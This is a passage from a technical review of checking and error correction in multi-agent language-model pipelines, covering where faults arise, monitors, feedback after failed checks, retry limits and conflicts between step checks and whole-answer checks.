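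In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. It first affected the task's goals, plans or facts in 71 runs, and messages or the division of work between agents in 11. Only one fault began when an agent delivered the final result. A test that plants faults only at the last handoff would therefore poorly represent how these systems fail.

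Testing the checks only with wrong numbers is also too narrow. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve 436 problems by writing programs, which a computer then ran. The strongest models' remaining errors came less from calculation than from poor judgment, such as using a standard method in conditions where it does not apply. A tester could imitate such errors by replacing one region's method with a plausible wrong one, such as measuring electricity at the battery when the question asks for electricity at the socket.

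In Dubey's tests, a statistical monitor trained on normal runs to detect unusual behaviour caught many planted faults, such as agents stuck in a loop, but did poorly on real failures. Of 30 runs with no planted faults, 11 failed on their own. The monitor caught only one of three runs with invented figures, and it ranked the failed runs as no more suspicious than the successful ones. A simple rule that checked whether the run had ended with an answer caught all seven runs that had stopped silently. The samples are small, but these results are a good reason to keep every real failure and add it to the test set.

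### Responding to a failed check

A check helps only if the pipeline acts on the result. Singh and Pawar compared their pipeline with no checks, with a number matcher at the end, and with the same matcher after every agent. The planted figures survived in 60.7%, 58.4% and 16.2% of cases respectively. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the matcher at the end could only flag faults, and there was no later agent to correct them, so the 58.4% does not measure how many faults it detected. The results could have been quite different if it had been able to reject the report or send it back.

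The right response depends on which check failed and why.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The total exceeds a hard bound | Reject it and look for a wrong unit |
| The number of cars does not match the registry | Find the duplicate or missing region and add up the list again in code |
| A re-estimate disagrees with the total | Compare the inputs of both with a third source |
| The source documents contradict each other | Escalate to the person who asked the question |
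| The software could not run the check | Report "not run" and repair the check |

Rejecting an answer that fails a check is the safe default, but it can discard correct answers, which matters when there is no second attempt. Iyengar reports that using a model judge to filter an agent's single attempt at each of a set of programming problems lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions. Rejection can still be the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

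The size of the discrepancy is often the best clue to where the fault is. A ratio of exactly 100 suggests a mistaken unit. If multiplying the national figures gives 2.16 TWh, the regions add up to 2.42 TWh, and the smallest region's figure equals the difference of 0.26 TWh, the fault may involve that region. When the discrepancy gives no clue, the pipeline can replace one part's output at a time with a value from another source and see which replacement makes the check pass.

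Models are poor at diagnosing where a failure began. Dubey cites work by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in which automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the responsible step in only 14.2%. Faults tend to enter early, so it makes sense to start the search at the beginning of the run.

Restoring an agent's earlier state and continuing from there is often not enough to fix a failure. According to Wang and colleagues, this would have worked in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 of them, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

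When a check fails, the pipeline should return the discrepancy to the solver. Dubey took 55 runs that the rule-based checks had correctly flagged and reran each one from the last step at which the agent gathered facts, using different messages.

| What the agent received | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
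| The failed check and the values involved | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, only the last message was clearly better than a fresh attempt. Including the values added no benefit, although nearly half of the messages with values contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It made no correct answers wrong, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct answers. The agents used small models, so stronger models may respond differently.

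Feedback can also do harm. When models received the difference in a balance sheet, they became worse at reporting contradictory documents. Even when feedback is correct, agents do not always follow it fully. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the matcher intervened 266 times and was wrong only once, but in 87 cases the next agent dropped the wrong figure without adopting the correct one.

Retrying doesn't help when the problem lies outside the model, because a broken tool will return the same broken result. Such cases should be escalated to a person or a separate process, along with the answer, the failed check and both values. The process that receives them also needs testing. Dubey planned to send suspicious steps to a model judge and assumed it would detect 90% of failures. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected 55%, which cut the expected benefit of escalation by about half.

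### Correcting errors during the reasoning

Some checks can run before the model gives a final answer. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a program that reads a model's mathematical reasoning as the model writes it. The program picks out equations, inserts test numbers and compares the two sides. If they differ, it stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a short note that the line is wrong. The note can include the values of the two sides but not the correct derivation. The model then continues from the note.

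The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems with three open models. Depending on the model, the program found a violation in 22 to 72% of wrong answers, and 21 to 51% of those flagged answers ended up correct when it intervened. Some would have been corrected on a second attempt anyway, so comparing the accuracy of flagged answers with and without the notes is fairer. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points higher with the notes.

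| Model | Correct without notes | Correct with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The notes made the answers only 6 to 7% longer. Most of Qwen3-30B's gain came from problems that it solved only some of the time, which suggests that the notes prevent slips but do not supply missing knowledge.

The same violations would be a poor reason to reject an answer. The program intervened in 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% were wrong without it. Since it found violations in at most 72% of wrong answers, it must also have found them in roughly 40% of correct ones. Some were false alarms, and others were presumably slips that the model later corrected. A short note does little harm in these cases, but a rejection would discard a correct answer.

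The program checks each equation without reference to the question. It cannot detect a misread problem or a correct calculation from a wrong premise, so it would miss fault C.

### When the checked pipeline does worse than the plain model

Splitting up a question can introduce more errors than the checks remove. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built an agent that splits a mathematics problem into parts, solves them, verifies them with a symbolic algebra program and combines the results. In three runs on 20 problems, the agent solved 16, 15 and 13. The same kind of model, working alone, solved all 20 every time.

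Yin attributes the agent's results mainly to how the problems were split into subproblems. The verification program had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem, which made even a correct verdict useless. The plain model's perfect score left no room for improvement, so the experiment cannot show whether checks would help on harder problems.

The final check caught one error that no step check could detect. The agent's combined answer was the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and the agent corrected it after the check. This is a single example, and Yin did not measure how often the checks raised false alarms.

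Xu and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Their pipeline used GPT-4.1 to plan and the weaker GPT-4o mini to solve the parts. On olympiad problems, it solved 21.4% without checks, 29.0% with a general model judge and 41.2% with checks written for each part. GPT-4.1 working alone with tools solved 40.8%, so the checks did little more than make up for splitting the problems and using a weaker solver. With o3 as the planner, the pipeline beat the single model by 68.4% to 58.6%. Before adding checks, designers should find out whether a single model does better than their pipeline.

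### Retrying until a check passes

The simplest response to a failed check is to try again, and many pipelines repeat this until an answer passes. Suppose a check passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 96%

If the solver is right only 10% of the time, the share is 21%. More attempts do not change either figure. They only make it more likely that some answer will pass. Iyengar gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Then the chance of releasing a correct answer within N attempts is

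(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted answers, and it sets a ceiling that no number of attempts can exceed.

Real pipelines receive both easy and hard questions, and retrying changes the mix of answers they release. The table assumes 800 easy questions, which the solver gets right 90% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time.

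| Attempts allowed | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | No answer | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 703 | 104 | 193 | 87% |
| 2 | 785 | 147 | 68 | 84% |
| 5 | 804 | 186 | 10 | 81% |
| 10 | 806 | 194 | 0 | 81% |

The second attempt adds 82 correct answers and 43 wrong ones, and the next three together add 19 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Answers that pass on the first attempt are correct 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the second and 32% for the third to fifth. The pipeline should therefore store the number of attempts with each answer and treat late passes as less reliable.

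*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in training data, where many attempts let in solutions that would rarely have passed otherwise. Xu and colleagues' pipeline retries each part up to three times and then makes a new plan. Its checks passed a wrong answer on 55.4% of the olympiad problems.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this using model-written programs, checked by short test suites that let some faulty programs pass. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

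Like model judges, short test suites are worse at detecting errors by stronger solvers. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A passing program from a strong model is still more likely to be correct, because the model writes far fewer wrong programs.

Iyengar recommends running a pilot on questions with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each, to choose the number of attempts and judge calls. The formula also assumes that attempts at the same question are independent. If the solver repeats one wrong answer and a rule-based check passes it, every retry will pass too. A stricter final check that gives the solver no feedback, like DualityCert's, limits how far retries can adapt an answer to the check.

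### When the parts look sound and the whole looks wrong

Sometimes every step check passes but a check on the whole answer fails. Courts can face a similar conflict. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
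| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars described this paradox in the 1980s, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits Christian List and Philip Pettit with first treating it mathematically, in 2002. Their work started the field of judgment aggregation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two ways to resolve the conflict. A premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so the defendant is liable. A conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on the conclusion, so the defendant is not liable.

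Accepting the conclusion does not settle the premises. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that this may be enough in law but not for the general problem. In a pipeline, this means knowing that the total is wrong but not which part to fix.

A pipeline doesn't have to favour one side as a matter of principle, because its designers can measure how often each kind of check is wrong. Let w be the chance that the answer is wrong even though every step check passed. Let d be the whole-answer check's detection rate on such answers and f its false-alarm rate. After the whole-answer check fails, the odds that the answer is wrong are

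w / (1 − w) × d / f

Suppose each of five parts still has a 2% chance of being wrong after its step check, and the assembling step has a 3% chance of introducing an error. Then the chance that the whole answer is wrong is w = 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.97 ≈ 12%. The table shows the result for three whole-answer checks. The judge's rates are those for a model judge on mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, and the other rates are illustrative.

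| Whole-answer check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | 60% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Precise re-estimate | 60% | 5% | 63% |
| Model judge | 66% | 16% | 37% |

A failed hard bound should overrule passing checks on the parts, while a model judge's objection is more likely to be a false alarm. How far to trust the judge can depend on how often the pipeline is right. In Luo and colleagues' tests of agents that checked their own work, 93% of the reported errors were real, partly because two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 41% would be real in a pipeline that is right 90% of the time.

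The calculation of w also assumes that the parts fail independently. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that this assumption often does not hold in agent workflows. If there is a further 5% chance that all the regional calls misread the same unit, w rises to 17%, and the chance that an answer flagged by the re-estimate is wrong rises from 63% to 71%.

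An exact check on the final answer can settle the conflict outright. In one of Xu and colleagues' olympiad problems, the task was to find a value of x that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The solver rearranged the equation to isolate a, found that the denominator was zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as values of x that are never solutions. The step check passed. A check on the final answer then put both values back into the original equation and found that the left side is always 16 at x = 2, so 2 is never a solution, but always zero at x = −2, so −2 is a solution for every a. The pipeline returned this finding to the solver, which corrected its answer to 2.

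The judge's objection raises the chance of error from 12% to 37%, so when no exact check exists, the pipeline should hold the answer back while it looks for evidence that neither side has used. In the electricity example, that could be a sample of odometer readings.
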